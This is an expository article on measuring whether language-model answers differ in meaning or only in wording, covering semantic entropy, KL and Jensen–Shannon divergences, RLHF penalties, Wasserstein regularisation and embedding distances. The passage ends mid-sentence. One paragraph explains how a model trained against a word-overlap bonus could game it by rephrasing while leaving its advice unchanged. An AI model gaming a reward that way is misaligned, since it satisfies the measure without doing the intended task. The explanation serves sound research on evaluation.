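# Measuring whether language-model answers differ in meaning or only in wording

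## Wording, meaning and the two errors a measure can make

A large language model can word the same answer in many ways, and a single added word can reverse an answer's meaning. Researchers who compare model answers therefore need measures that respond to meaning rather than wording. They use these measures to identify questions on which a model is guessing, to check whether further training has changed its advice, and sometimes in training itself. The three main families of measures use the probabilities a model gives to words, distances between embeddings (vectors that a second model assigns to whole texts), and groupings of answers that imply one another.

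### How one model produces several wordings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the part of the answer written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write as

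p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

where x is the question, s the answer and s₁, s₂, s₃ its tokens in order. If the program always takes the most probable token, the text comes out the same each time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, then one input can yield different outputs, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out in their survey of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. Their example is a pair of answers, "10 cents" and "$0.10", that differ token by token and name the same sum.

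Suppose a patient asks, "Should I take my tablet before surgery?" A model begins its answer with "Take the tablet" with probability 0.6 and "Yes" with probability 0.4. After "Take the tablet" it continues with "before surgery" with probability 0.7 and "prior to surgery" with probability 0.3. After "Yes" it always continues with "swallow it ahead of the operation". The three possible answers have probabilities 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40. They all give the patient the same instruction, although no single wording has a probability of one half or more.

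Entropy measures this spread. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). It equals 0 when one outcome has all the probability and 0.69 when two outcomes are equally likely, as in a coin toss. The three wordings of the tablet answer have an entropy of 1.04. Because they all mean the same thing, adding their probabilities together leaves one outcome, and the entropy falls to 0. Both calculations use the same token probabilities, but the first treats each wording as an outcome and the second treats each meaning as one.

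### Sameness of meaning, and why it needs a question

The surface form of a text is its words, their order, its length and its layout, as opposed to what it says. A paraphrase changes the surface form and keeps the meaning. To count answers by meaning, one needs a rule that decides for any two texts whether they mean the same, and Kuhn and colleagues require the rule to be an equivalence relation. Such a relation has three properties:

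- It is reflexive: every text means the same as itself.
- It is symmetric: if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- It is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

Sorting texts by meaning requires these conditions. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) cites the standard result that an equivalence relation is necessary and sufficient for dividing a set of texts into groups that do not overlap. Each group is a meaning class, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings in it.

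Natural-seeming rules can fail the conditions. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of emergent language among language-model agents, uses a judge model that compares who does what to what and ignores shared words, so "rotate the disk" and "turn the platter" count as the same. For one task, the instructions also tell the judge to give full marks to a reading that adds detail, provided the detail doesn't conflict with the intended meaning. This rule is sensible for grading but isn't symmetric. "Take the tablet before surgery with a sip of water" would get full marks as a reading of "Take the tablet before surgery", but the reverse would not, because the shorter text omits the water.

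Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1 October 1998" and others "in 1998". Their method put the date and the year in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable, although the difference was probably irrelevant to that question. Treating compatible answers as the same would avoid this error but cause another, because compatibility is not transitive. The answer "in 1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "1 March 1998", which contradict each other.

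Philosophers of language have met the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* notes that people may care about the difference between two situations but not about the difference between either one and a third. Most practical methods impose transitivity. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers about images, links answers pair by pair and then merges every chain of links into one group, so one wrong link can join two groups that should be separate.

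Whether two texts mean the same also depends on the question they answer. "Paris" on its own asserts nothing. It means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but not when it answers "Where were you born?" Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, formalize this idea by treating a question as a division of all the ways the world might be into non-overlapping blocks, one for each complete answer. A yes-or-no question has two blocks. "Who is coming?", asked about two people, has four: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Two texts give the same answer when they pick out the same block.

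Whether two answers share a meaning can depend on the question. "Do not take the tablet before surgery" and "No, leave it until the operation is over" both answer no to the patient's yes-or-no question, so they belong in one meaning class. If the question is "When should I take my tablet?", they belong in different classes, because the second gives a time and the first only rules some times out.

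No single list of English sentences that mean the same would serve every purpose. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) reaches this view from statistics. It defines equivalence relative to a task and rejects shared vocabulary, similar embeddings and matching labels from a language model as definitions. It allows tests on controlled changes, such as reordering the evidence, turning prose into bullet points or writing a number another way, but it does not treat free paraphrases as automatically equivalent.

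Whether two texts give the same answer can depend on what the person asking knows, as well as on the question. Groenendijk and Stokhof observe that a name and a description can be logically independent and still answer a question equally well, if the person asking knows whom the description fits. A hospital colleague who knows that Dr Okafor is the head of surgery would take "Dr Okafor will operate" and "The head of surgery will operate" as the same answer, but the patient might not. A measure given only the question and the two texts cannot distinguish these cases.

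### Three comparisons that people confuse

The simplest task is to compare two answers to a question and return a verdict or a score. This does not measure how often the model would give either answer.

Measuring spread is a different task, in which a researcher asks one model the same question many times and measures how much the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question, changing only the random seed. A small spread shows that the model is consistent, but not that it is right. Liang and colleagues give an example of a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agree and are all wrong.

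The third task is to check whether two distributions contain the same answers with the same frequencies. The distributions usually come from two models, or from one model before and after training. If models A and B each tell half of their patients to take the tablet and the other half not to, each has an entropy of 0.69 and the distance between the distributions is zero. Yet an answer drawn from A will contradict one drawn from B half of the time. If A instead always says yes and B always says no, both entropies fall to zero, so comparing them shows no difference between the models, even though the distance is as large as it can be.

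A mild form of this confusion also appears in published work. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tests whether rewording a question shifts a model's confidence. For each of 1,500 facts, it samples 16 answers to each of two phrasings and compares the share of answers that fall into the largest meaning class. The share differed between phrasings by 0.163 on average. Some of that is sampling noise, since a share estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of up to 0.125. The comparison also uses only the size of the largest class, so it would show no difference if a rewording changed all 16 answers from yes to no.

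Counting by meaning makes the second and third tasks depend on the first, because a person or a program has to decide which sampled answers belong together. A cluster is a group of answers that a method treats as one meaning class, and the method can group answers wrongly. Liang and colleagues note that a distribution over meanings is only as faithful as the test used to decide whether answers mean the same thing.

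### False difference and false sameness

That test can go wrong in two ways. A false difference occurs when a measure classifies two answers with the same meaning as different, and a false sameness occurs when it classifies two answers with different meanings as the same.

The two errors, splitting answers that share a meaning and merging answers that differ in meaning, change the entropy in opposite directions. If sixteen answers all tell the patient to take the tablet and a method wrongly splits them into clusters of ten and six, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.66. If eight answers say yes and eight say no, and the method merges them, the entropy drops from 0.69 to 0. Over a large benchmark the two errors can partly cancel, so the average can look plausible even when many individual judgments are wrong.

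A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a method makes. Matta and colleagues, who use a language model to cluster answers, name both errors as risks. They cite an audit that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, where most mistakes split long-winded refusals into separate clusters. That is reassuring for short factual questions, where paraphrase is easiest to recognize, but it is weaker evidence about advice or argument. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports the share of prompts on which one cluster holds both an answer that matches the reference and an answer that doesn't. This measure detects only false sameness, so a method that put every answer in its own cluster would get a perfect result.

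A fair test therefore has to vary meaning and wording separately. The table compares four variants with the reference answer "Take the tablet before surgery", still in reply to the patient's yes-or-no question. The last column gives word overlap, a deliberately crude measure calculated as the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Variant | Meaning | Wording | Word overlap with the reference |
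|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the tablet prior to surgery" | same | close | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| "Yes, swallow it ahead of the operation" | same | distant | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| "Do not take the tablet before surgery" | opposite | close | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| "No, leave it until the operation is over" | opposite | distant | 1/12 = 0.08 |

The answer that would harm the patient has the highest overlap. If we treat two texts as the same whenever their overlap exceeds 0.5, the distant paraphrase produces a false difference and the inserted "not" produces a false sameness. The other two variants are classified correctly, but only because their similarity in wording happens to match their similarity in meaning. Word overlap would therefore get a perfect score on a test set made up only of close paraphrases and distant contradictions.

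The usual metric for such a test is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Here the positive cases are the two variants with the same meaning. Overlap ranks two of the four positive-negative pairs correctly (0.57 and 0.09 both exceed 0.08, but neither exceeds 0.71), so the AUROC is 2/4, or 0.5. It would be 1 on the first and last variants alone, and 0 on the middle two.

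What an AUROC measures depends on what was counted as the positive case. Farquhar and colleagues and Matta and colleagues both use it to measure whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Matta and colleagues report 0.825 for confidence based on the share of samples that agree, against 0.559 and 0.596 for two rival estimates. This is good evidence that agreement among samples helps to predict mistakes, but only indirect evidence about the clustering, since a method could put a fair number of answers in the wrong cluster and still rank the questions well.

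These errors matter more when the measure is used in training, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever raises its reward, including mistakes in the measure. Suppose a developer wants varied advice and adds a bonus of one minus the word overlap with the reference. "Yes, swallow it ahead of the operation", a harmless paraphrase, scores 0.91, while "Do not take the tablet before surgery", a dangerous reversal, scores 0.29. The model can therefore get most of the bonus by rephrasing, without ever changing its advice. If the developer instead wants a retrained model to keep its old advice and uses the same quantity as a penalty, the paraphrase is penalised by 0.91 and the reversal by only 0.29. A measure that is wrong on a few answers in a hundred when researchers only read the scores may be wrong far more often after training, because optimisation favours the answers that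 the measure wrongly rewards, a problem known as gaming.

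## Divergences computed from token likelihoods

Word overlap uses only the text of an answer, but a language model also assigns that text a probability. Researchers can therefore compare two models by the probabilities they give to the same answers. A token-likelihood divergence summarizes the difference between those probabilities in a single number. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, list several uses for one such measure, the KL divergence. It can help keep a model close to an earlier version during training, show how much a prompt changes a model's output, and help a small model imitate a large one. Because the calculation treats every wording as a separate outcome, it can be a misleading measure of differences in meaning.

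### The KL and Jensen–Shannon formulas

Suppose three models answer the question "What is the capital of France?" and only ever give the answers below.

| Answer | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

P and Q both name Paris nine times in ten and differ only in phrasing. R names London four times in ten, while P names it once in ten. A measure of meaning should therefore put P closer to Q than to R.

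The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over answers drawn from P. It equals 0 when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For P and Q the three terms are 0.8047, −0.2773 and 0, which add up to 0.527 nats. For P and R they are 0, 0.5545 and −0.1386, which add up to 0.416. KL thus ranks the pure rewording as a larger change than a fourfold rise in wrong answers.

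KL depends on the order of the two models. KL(Q‖P) is 0.394 and KL(R‖P) is 0.416, so the ranking is correct in this direction, by a margin of 0.02. KL also becomes infinite if the first model can give an answer to which the second assigns zero probability.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence has neither of these awkward properties. Let M be the even mixture of P and Q, and let H stand for entropy. Then

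JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

which equals the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693. In the example, M gives the three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and JS(P, Q) is 0.107. JS(P, R) is 0.096. The rewording again gets the higher score, because the JS formula also counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes.

### How KL adds up over tokens

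The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. KL inherits this structure. Amini and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work by Malagutti and colleagues, in which a prefix is any opening stretch of an answer, including the empty one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(prefix) · KL(P(next token | prefix) ‖ Q(next token | prefix))

At each prefix, one compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and weights the result by how often P reaches that prefix.

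The model that answered the patient's question about the tablet begins with "Take the tablet" with probability 0.6 and "Yes" with probability 0.4. After "Take the tablet", it continues with "before surgery" with probability 0.7 and "prior to surgery" with probability 0.3. Suppose a second model gives the two openings probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the two endings 0.5 each. The opening contributes 0.192 nats to the KL divergence. The ending has a KL of 0.082 nats, but the first model reaches it with probability 0.6, so it contributes 0.049. The total is 0.241 nats, the same as the formula gives for the three complete answers, even though all three tell the patient the same thing.

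No term in the sum is negative, so extra tokens can never lower the total. KL can therefore grow with the length of an answer even when the meaning stays the same. If a model moves from an even split on a yes-or-no question to 90% yes, the change contributes 0.37 nats of KL relative to the old model. A slight difference in style of 0.01 nats per token adds up to as much after 37 tokens, or about two sentences.

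In the capital-city example, P and Q differ only in the probabilities they assign to "Paris" and "It's" as the first token. After "It's", both assign "Paris" probability 1. The formula therefore shows that all 0.527 nats come from whether the answer starts with "It's", an optional word that doesn't change its meaning.

### Estimating KL from samples

A model can write infinitely many answers, so researchers can't add up the terms for all of them. Instead, they usually draw answers from P and average the log-ratio ln [P(y) / Q(y)], which is called the Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased (right on average), but single draws can be far off. For P and Q, the true divergence is 0.527, but a draw of "Paris" gives 1.61 and a draw of "It's Paris" gives −0.69. The negative value comes up four times in ten, although KL can never be negative.

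Many training programs use a variant John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages to zero, so the estimate stays unbiased in theory, and no single draw can give a negative value. "It's Paris" now gives 0.31 and "Paris" gives 0.81. The estimate becomes unstable when Q gives an answer far more probability than P does, because Q(y)/P(y) is then very large.

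Amini and colleagues propose a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, named after a statistical theorem on reducing variance by averaging out part of the randomness. They still draw whole answers from P, but at each position they replace the log-ratio of the drawn token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. For the two tablet models, the Monte Carlo estimate from one answer is 1.03, 0.18 or −0.56. The new estimate is 0.27 if the answer starts with "Take the tablet" and 0.19 if it starts with "Yes". Both methods average 0.241, but the new estimate is never negative and never has higher variance than the Monte Carlo estimate. It adds little computation, since a model already computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens before one is drawn.

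To test the estimators, Amini and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews and trained it further to write positive ones. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The average KL between the new model and the old one was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the Monte Carlo estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the Rao–Blackwellized one 0.11. With ten samples, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03. Schulman's version gave an estimate of 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the error to numerical instability on negative reviews, which were likely under the old model but not under the new one.

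The estimator also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each method, using different penalty strengths, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the original. Models trained with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator made up 76% of this group, and 95% of its members with a KL below 5. This is good evidence that less noise makes training steadier, though it comes from one small model and one task. The improvement doesn't help separate differences in wording from differences in meaning, because both estimators estimate the same quantity.

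Both estimates also need token probabilities from the two models, and the sum over tokens works only if the models split text into the same tokens. A researcher who can see only a model's finished answers cannot calculate either.

### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

KL has its most direct effect on models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model on example answers and keep a copy as the reference. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. In the last stage they adjust the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, write the quantity to maximize as

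average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the training program subtracts β times the log-ratio at each token and adds the reward at the end of the answer.

According to Amini and colleagues, the penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model and to keep the text fluent. Fluency is a matter of wording, so a penalty that responds to wording makes sense for that purpose. It is less well suited to preserving the model's advice. If P is the reference, a trained model that behaves like Q, which changes the phrasing, incurs a penalty of 0.394β. That is almost as large as the 0.416β incurred by a model that behaves like R, which names the wrong capital four times as often.

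### Splitting KL into meaning and wording

The two kinds of change can be separated exactly if the meaning classes are known. Let c be the meaning class of answer y. The probability of the answer is the probability of its class times the probability of the wording within that class, or P(y) = P(c) · P(y | c). The same holds for Q, so

ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = ln [P(c) / Q(c)] + ln [P(y | c) / Q(y | c)]

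Averaging both sides over answers drawn from P gives

KL over answers = KL over meaning classes + Σ P(c) · KL(wordings within c)

where each KL compares P with Q. The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. The meaning part can therefore never exceed the KL over token sequences. The two are equal only when both models use the same mix of wordings within every class that P uses.

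The capital-city example has two classes, Paris and London. P and Q both give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the meaning part of KL(P‖Q) is 0. Within the Paris class, P divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the ratio 5 to 4, and Q divides it in the ratio 1 to 8. The KL divergence between these two wording distributions is 0.586, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.527, which is all of KL(P‖Q). R gives the two classes 0.6 and 0.4, so the meaning part of KL(P‖R) is 0.9 ln (0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.4), or 0.226. JS is an average of two KL divergences, so it splits in the same way.

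| Comparison | Total | Meaning part | Wording part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.527 | 0 | 0.527 |
| KL(P‖R) | 0.416 | 0.226 | 0.190 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.394 | 0 | 0.394 |
| KL(R‖P) | 0.416 | 0.311 | 0.105 |
| JS(P, Q) | 0.107 | 0 | 0.107 |
| JS(P, R) | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.033 |

The meaning part ranks R as further from P than Q in every comparison.

A small KL limits how much the distribution over meanings can differ between two models, even when the meaning classes are unknown. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any group of answers can differ between the models by at most √(KL/2). If the KL is 0.02 nats, no meaning class can differ in probability by more than 0.1. A large KL gives no useful limit, and it doesn't show that the meaning has changed. In the film-review experiment, the average KL was 6.76 nats, which gives a limit of 1.84 and so rules out nothing, because probabilities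 cannot differ by more than 1.

If the reward in RLHF depended only on an answer's meaning, new phrasing would increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so the ideal trained model would keep the reference model's mix of wordings within each class. If the reward also depends on style, the trained model can increase it by changing its phrasing. The penalty counts a nat of new phrasing the same as a nat of changed advice, so a developer who raises β to protect the advice also suppresses harmless rewording.

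The main objection is that researchers can't observe the true meaning classes. They have to substitute clusters, and clustering mistakes change the result. If a method wrongly separates "Paris" from "It's Paris", the apparent meaning part of KL(P‖Q) rises from 0 to 0.527. If it wrongly merges all three answers, the meaning part of KL(P‖R) drops from 0.226 to 0. Depending on the grouping, the estimate can be anywhere from zero to the full KL. Each class also contains too many wordings to list, so practical methods estimate the classes from samples, for example by testing which answers entail one another.

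### How much of the difference is wording

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the split between meaning and wording comes from human speech. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, Sivan and Tsodyks (2024) studied 20 spoken stories about personal experiences, such as being in danger of death, collected by the linguist William Labov. They used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to estimate each clause's probability given the story so far, and took −log₂ of that probability as the clause's information in bits, so less likely clauses carry more bits. The average was about 40 bits per clause.

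To isolate the wording, Sivan and Tsodyks had GPT-4 rephrase each story clause by clause. They then gave Llama the rephrased story, with a prompt stating that the next text tells the same story in different words, and measured the probability of the original clauses again. Since the paraphrase already supplies the meaning, the remaining surprise should come from the wording alone. In one story, a boy scout gets cramp and starts yelling for help. That clause carried 25.2 bits at first and 14.0 once Llama had the paraphrase, so the meaning accounts for the other 11.2 bits. Across all the stories, the meaning came to about 20 bits per clause, or half the total.

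The subtraction uses the same factorization as the KL split, in which the probability of a clause is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording. The result is only indirect evidence about language models, because it measures how much information one text carries, whereas KL measures how far two models differ. Two models could differ almost entirely in wording or almost entirely in meaning. The method is also rough, and it gave some clauses negative information about meaning, which is impossible. It probably also counts some wording as meaning, because a paraphrase that reuses words from the original, such as "boy scouts", makes the original easier to predict.

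*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares base models, trained only to continue text, with versions that developers had tuned to act as assistants, to find which token choices change with tuning. The tuned model wrote an answer by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, Lin and colleagues gave the base model the same question and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, and shifted if it ranked the token below third.

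Across 1,000 examples with Llama 2, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% of the chosen tokens were among the base model's top three. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of positions were shifted. Tokens at shifted positions were often stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Here", and the KL divergence between the models shrank as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

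The counts don't fully support that conclusion. The frequently shifted tokens also include "cannot" and "sorry", which often open a refusal, and a refusal is a different answer from the advice it replaces. The procedure also gives the base model everything the tuned model has written so far. Suppose the tuned model begins its reply to the patient with "No" and the base model would have begun with "Yes". After "No", both models may well continue with the same words. There would then be one shifted position and many unshifted ones, even though the advice had reversed.

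The study used 2023 models with about seven billion parameters, and other kinds of training can change more than style. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, trained models by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems derived from computer programs. One of them, Qwen3-4B, improved from 15.6% to 28.3% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, so the training changed what the model answered as well as how it phrased its answers. *ADEPT* (2025) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method after further training on medical material and found that the shifted tokens were mostly medical terms. Whether a divergence between two models is mostly style therefore depends heavily on the kind of training.

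Classifying tokens by type is also an unreliable way to separate style from content. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics shifted words such as "But" and "So", while training on worked solutions shifted a wider range of tokens, including many irrelevant to the task. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes the tokens on which reasoning models and ordinary models disagree as mostly stylistic, though it bases this on an example. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) changed the prompt and kept the model the same, and again found the largest shifts on "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". Of the 50 tokens whose probability most often rose sharply, 36 were also among the 50 whose probability most often fell sharply. "Wait" can be a verbal habit or the start of a step in which a model corrects its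 answer, and only the text that follows shows which it is.

### Relative entropy over sets of synonyms

One way to repair KL is to build synonyms into the formula. Relative entropy is another name for KL, and Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, define a semantic version of it. They start from a mapping that assigns each meaning a set of interchangeable expressions, such as "happy", "joyful" and "joyous". The sets do not overlap, so they play the role of meaning classes. In the notation used above, Niu and Zhang define three quantities:

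- full: Σ P(y) ln [P(c) / Q(c)]
- partial, with classes for P only: Σ P(y) ln [P(c) / Q(y)]
- partial, with classes for Q only: Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(c)]

Summing P(y) within a meaning class gives P(c), so the full version is exactly the KL divergence over meaning classes, which is the meaning part of the split.

Unlike the version with classes for both models, the partial versions compare a whole class under one model with a single wording under the other. With classes for P only, the result is never below the ordinary KL. With classes for Q only, it is never above the ordinary KL and can be negative. In the capital-city example, the two results are 1.146 and −0.618, even though P and Q give every meaning the same probability. Comparing P with itself still gives 0.618 and −0.618. Niu and Zhang use partial quantities like these to study the limits of communication, but neither version works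 as a distance between the meanings of two models' answers.

Niu and Zhang suggest using semantic relative entropy instead of ordinary relative entropy when training neural networks for tasks such as classification. Their theory takes the sets of synonyms as given, but for free-form answers, deciding which answers are synonymous is the difficult part. The theory also does not cover ambiguous words such as "content", which Niu and Zhang list as a synonym of "happy" but which can also mean the material in a book.

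### Making similar tokens cheap to swap

Na and colleagues try a repair that needs no classes. They replace KL in the RLHF penalty with a Wasserstein distance, which measures the effort of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between tokens. For next-token distributions π and π′ it is

W(π, π′) = min Σ T(i, j) · c(i, j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens. T(i, j) is the amount of probability moved from token i to token j, and c(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit. The minimum is over all plans T that start from π and end at π′.

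The paper's example is a model that has to name what it sees in a picture of a small cat. In a simplified version, the reference model always says "cat", one trained model always says "kitten" and another always says "table". KL is infinite for both trained models and JS is 0.693 for both, so neither measure distinguishes them. If the distance from "cat" is set to 0.2 for "kitten" and 1 for "table", the Wasserstein distances are 0.2 and 1.

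For the cost, Na and colleagues use the distance between the vectors that represent the two tokens inside the reference model. Finding the cheapest plan for a whole vocabulary at every position would take too long, so they minimize a smoothed version,

Σ T(i, j) · c(i, j) − H(T)/λ

in which H(T) is the entropy of the plan up to a constant and λ is 100. A fast iterative method solves this and yields a penalty for each token, which the training program subtracts from the reward just as it would the KL penalty. They also keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and the 128 most probable tokens from each model. With these shortcuts, a training step takes only 2.5% longer than with KL.

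Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarize posts and to hold helpful conversations. GPT-4 then compared pairs of outputs on 50 examples, five times. The Wasserstein-trained model beat the KL-trained one in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on conversations. A JS penalty did worse than KL on both tasks, winning 20.4% and 42.4%. The Wasserstein advantage was smaller with other models, at 56.0% for Qwen1.5-1.8B on conversations and 53.2% for Gemma-7B on summaries. If the 53.2% also comes from 250 independent comparisons, its standard error is about 3 points, so it is compatible with no advantage.

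These win rates measure how good the answers are, and a penalty could improve them without tracking meaning any better. Na and colleagues tested meaning more directly with BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts using vectors for their words in context. They correlated the negative of each penalty with the BERTScore between the reference model's answer and the trained model's. The Wasserstein penalty had the higher correlation on both tasks, with 0.22 against 0.17 for KL on summaries and 0.17 against 0.02 on conversations. Even a correlation of 0.22 means that the penalty accounts for less than 5% of the variation in BERTScore. During training on summaries, the two penalties had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, so the Wasserstein penalty differs from KL less than its motivation suggests. BERTScore also compares vectors, so it may make some of the same errors as the Wasserstein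 penalty.

The word "not" is the obvious hard case for token similarity. The main experiments do not test it, but a small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the reference model almost always writes "You should take the tablet before your surgery". One trained model always writes "You should swallow the pill preceding your operation", which changes four words but keeps the meaning. Another always writes "You should not take the tablet before your surgery". The calculation assumes that the reference model gives each new word, including "not", a probability of 0.01 where it appears. It gives a swap between near-synonyms a weight of 0.3 and replacing "take" with "not" a weight of 1, and it omits the smoothing term.

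| Trained model | KL | Wasserstein | Meaning part of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four synonyms | 18.4 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| "not" added | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

KL penalizes the paraphrase four times as much as the reversal. The Wasserstein penalty removes most of that gap but is still larger for the paraphrase, even though it treats "not" as more than three times as far from "take" as a synonym is. This happens because both penalties add up over positions. A single "not" changes one position, after which the two models agree again, while a thorough paraphrase changes many. A larger distance for "not" would fix this example, and the cut-off at 512 neighbours might have that effect, because it treats all other tokens as infinitely far away. With any finite distance, though, a long enough paraphrase would still receive a larger penalty than the reversal.

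Raising the cost of "not" would also not help detect other reversals of meaning. "Before" and "after" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are probably close and the cost of swapping them is low. The swap reverses the advice when the question is "When should I take my tablet?" It matters much less when the question is "Does the surgeon need to know about my tablet?", because "Yes, tell her before you sign the form" and "Yes, tell her after you sign the form" both answer yes. The cost c(before, after) is the same in both cases because it depends only on the two tokens, not on the sentence or the question.

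## Distances between sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder takes a whole text as input and returns a single vector, its embedding, so the effect of swapping "before" for "after" can depend on the words around it. Researchers compare two answers by the angle between their embeddings. Developers use the same comparison in software that removes duplicate documents, reuses stored answers or checks that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The method takes little computation and is easy to use, but in tests so far the distance has reflected wording much more than meaning.

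### What an encoder learns

An encoder is usually a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The network computes a vector for each token, taking into account the tokens around it. It then combines these vectors into one, for example by averaging them, and scales the result to length 1. The smaller encoders in the study produce 384 numbers for any text, whether a phrase or a paragraph.

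Developers train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives the standard training loss, known as InfoNCE:

L = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the question and its matching passage. The sum runs over the matching passage and a set of non-matching ones, called negatives, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small when the matching passage scores well above every negative.

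The choice of negatives determines how much the encoder can learn. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) trains its encoder with a temperature of 0.02. At that temperature, if the matching passage has a similarity of 0.80 and the only negative has a similarity of 0.50, the loss is about 0.0000003, and the encoder learns almost nothing from that example. If the negative instead has a similarity of 0.79, the loss is 0.47.

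In the first stage of training, the negatives are the other texts in the same batch. Most of them concern other subjects, so an encoder can find the match by subject alone. The second stage of the Giga-Embeddings recipe adds hard negatives, drawn from passages that rank high for a question but aren't the right match. These share the question's subject, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they include a sentence and its denial. Search engines often shouldn't separate the two anyway. Someone who searches for advice on taking tablets before surgery needs both pages that recommend it and pages that warn against it.

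### Cosine distance and its averages

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(u, v). As *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) notes in its study of marketing ideas, the distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose an encoder had only three coordinates, representing the subject, the phrasing and the direction of the advice. Real encoders have hundreds of coordinates, and these don't each match a property we can name.

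| Answer | Vector |
|---|---|
| A: "Take the tablet before surgery" | (4, 2, 1) |
| B: "Yes, swallow it ahead of the operation" | (4, −2, 1) |
| C: "Do not take the tablet before surgery" | (4, 2, −1) |

Each vector has a squared length of 21. The cosine between A and its paraphrase B is (16 − 4 + 1)/21, or 0.62, and the cosine between A and its reversal C is (16 + 4 − 1)/21, or 0.90. The cosine distances are 0.38 and 0.10, so the reversal is much closer to A than the paraphrase is. A and C have opposite signs in the coordinate for the advice given, but that coordinate is too small to outweigh the one for phrasing.

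To measure the spread of n answers, researchers average the distance over all pairs:

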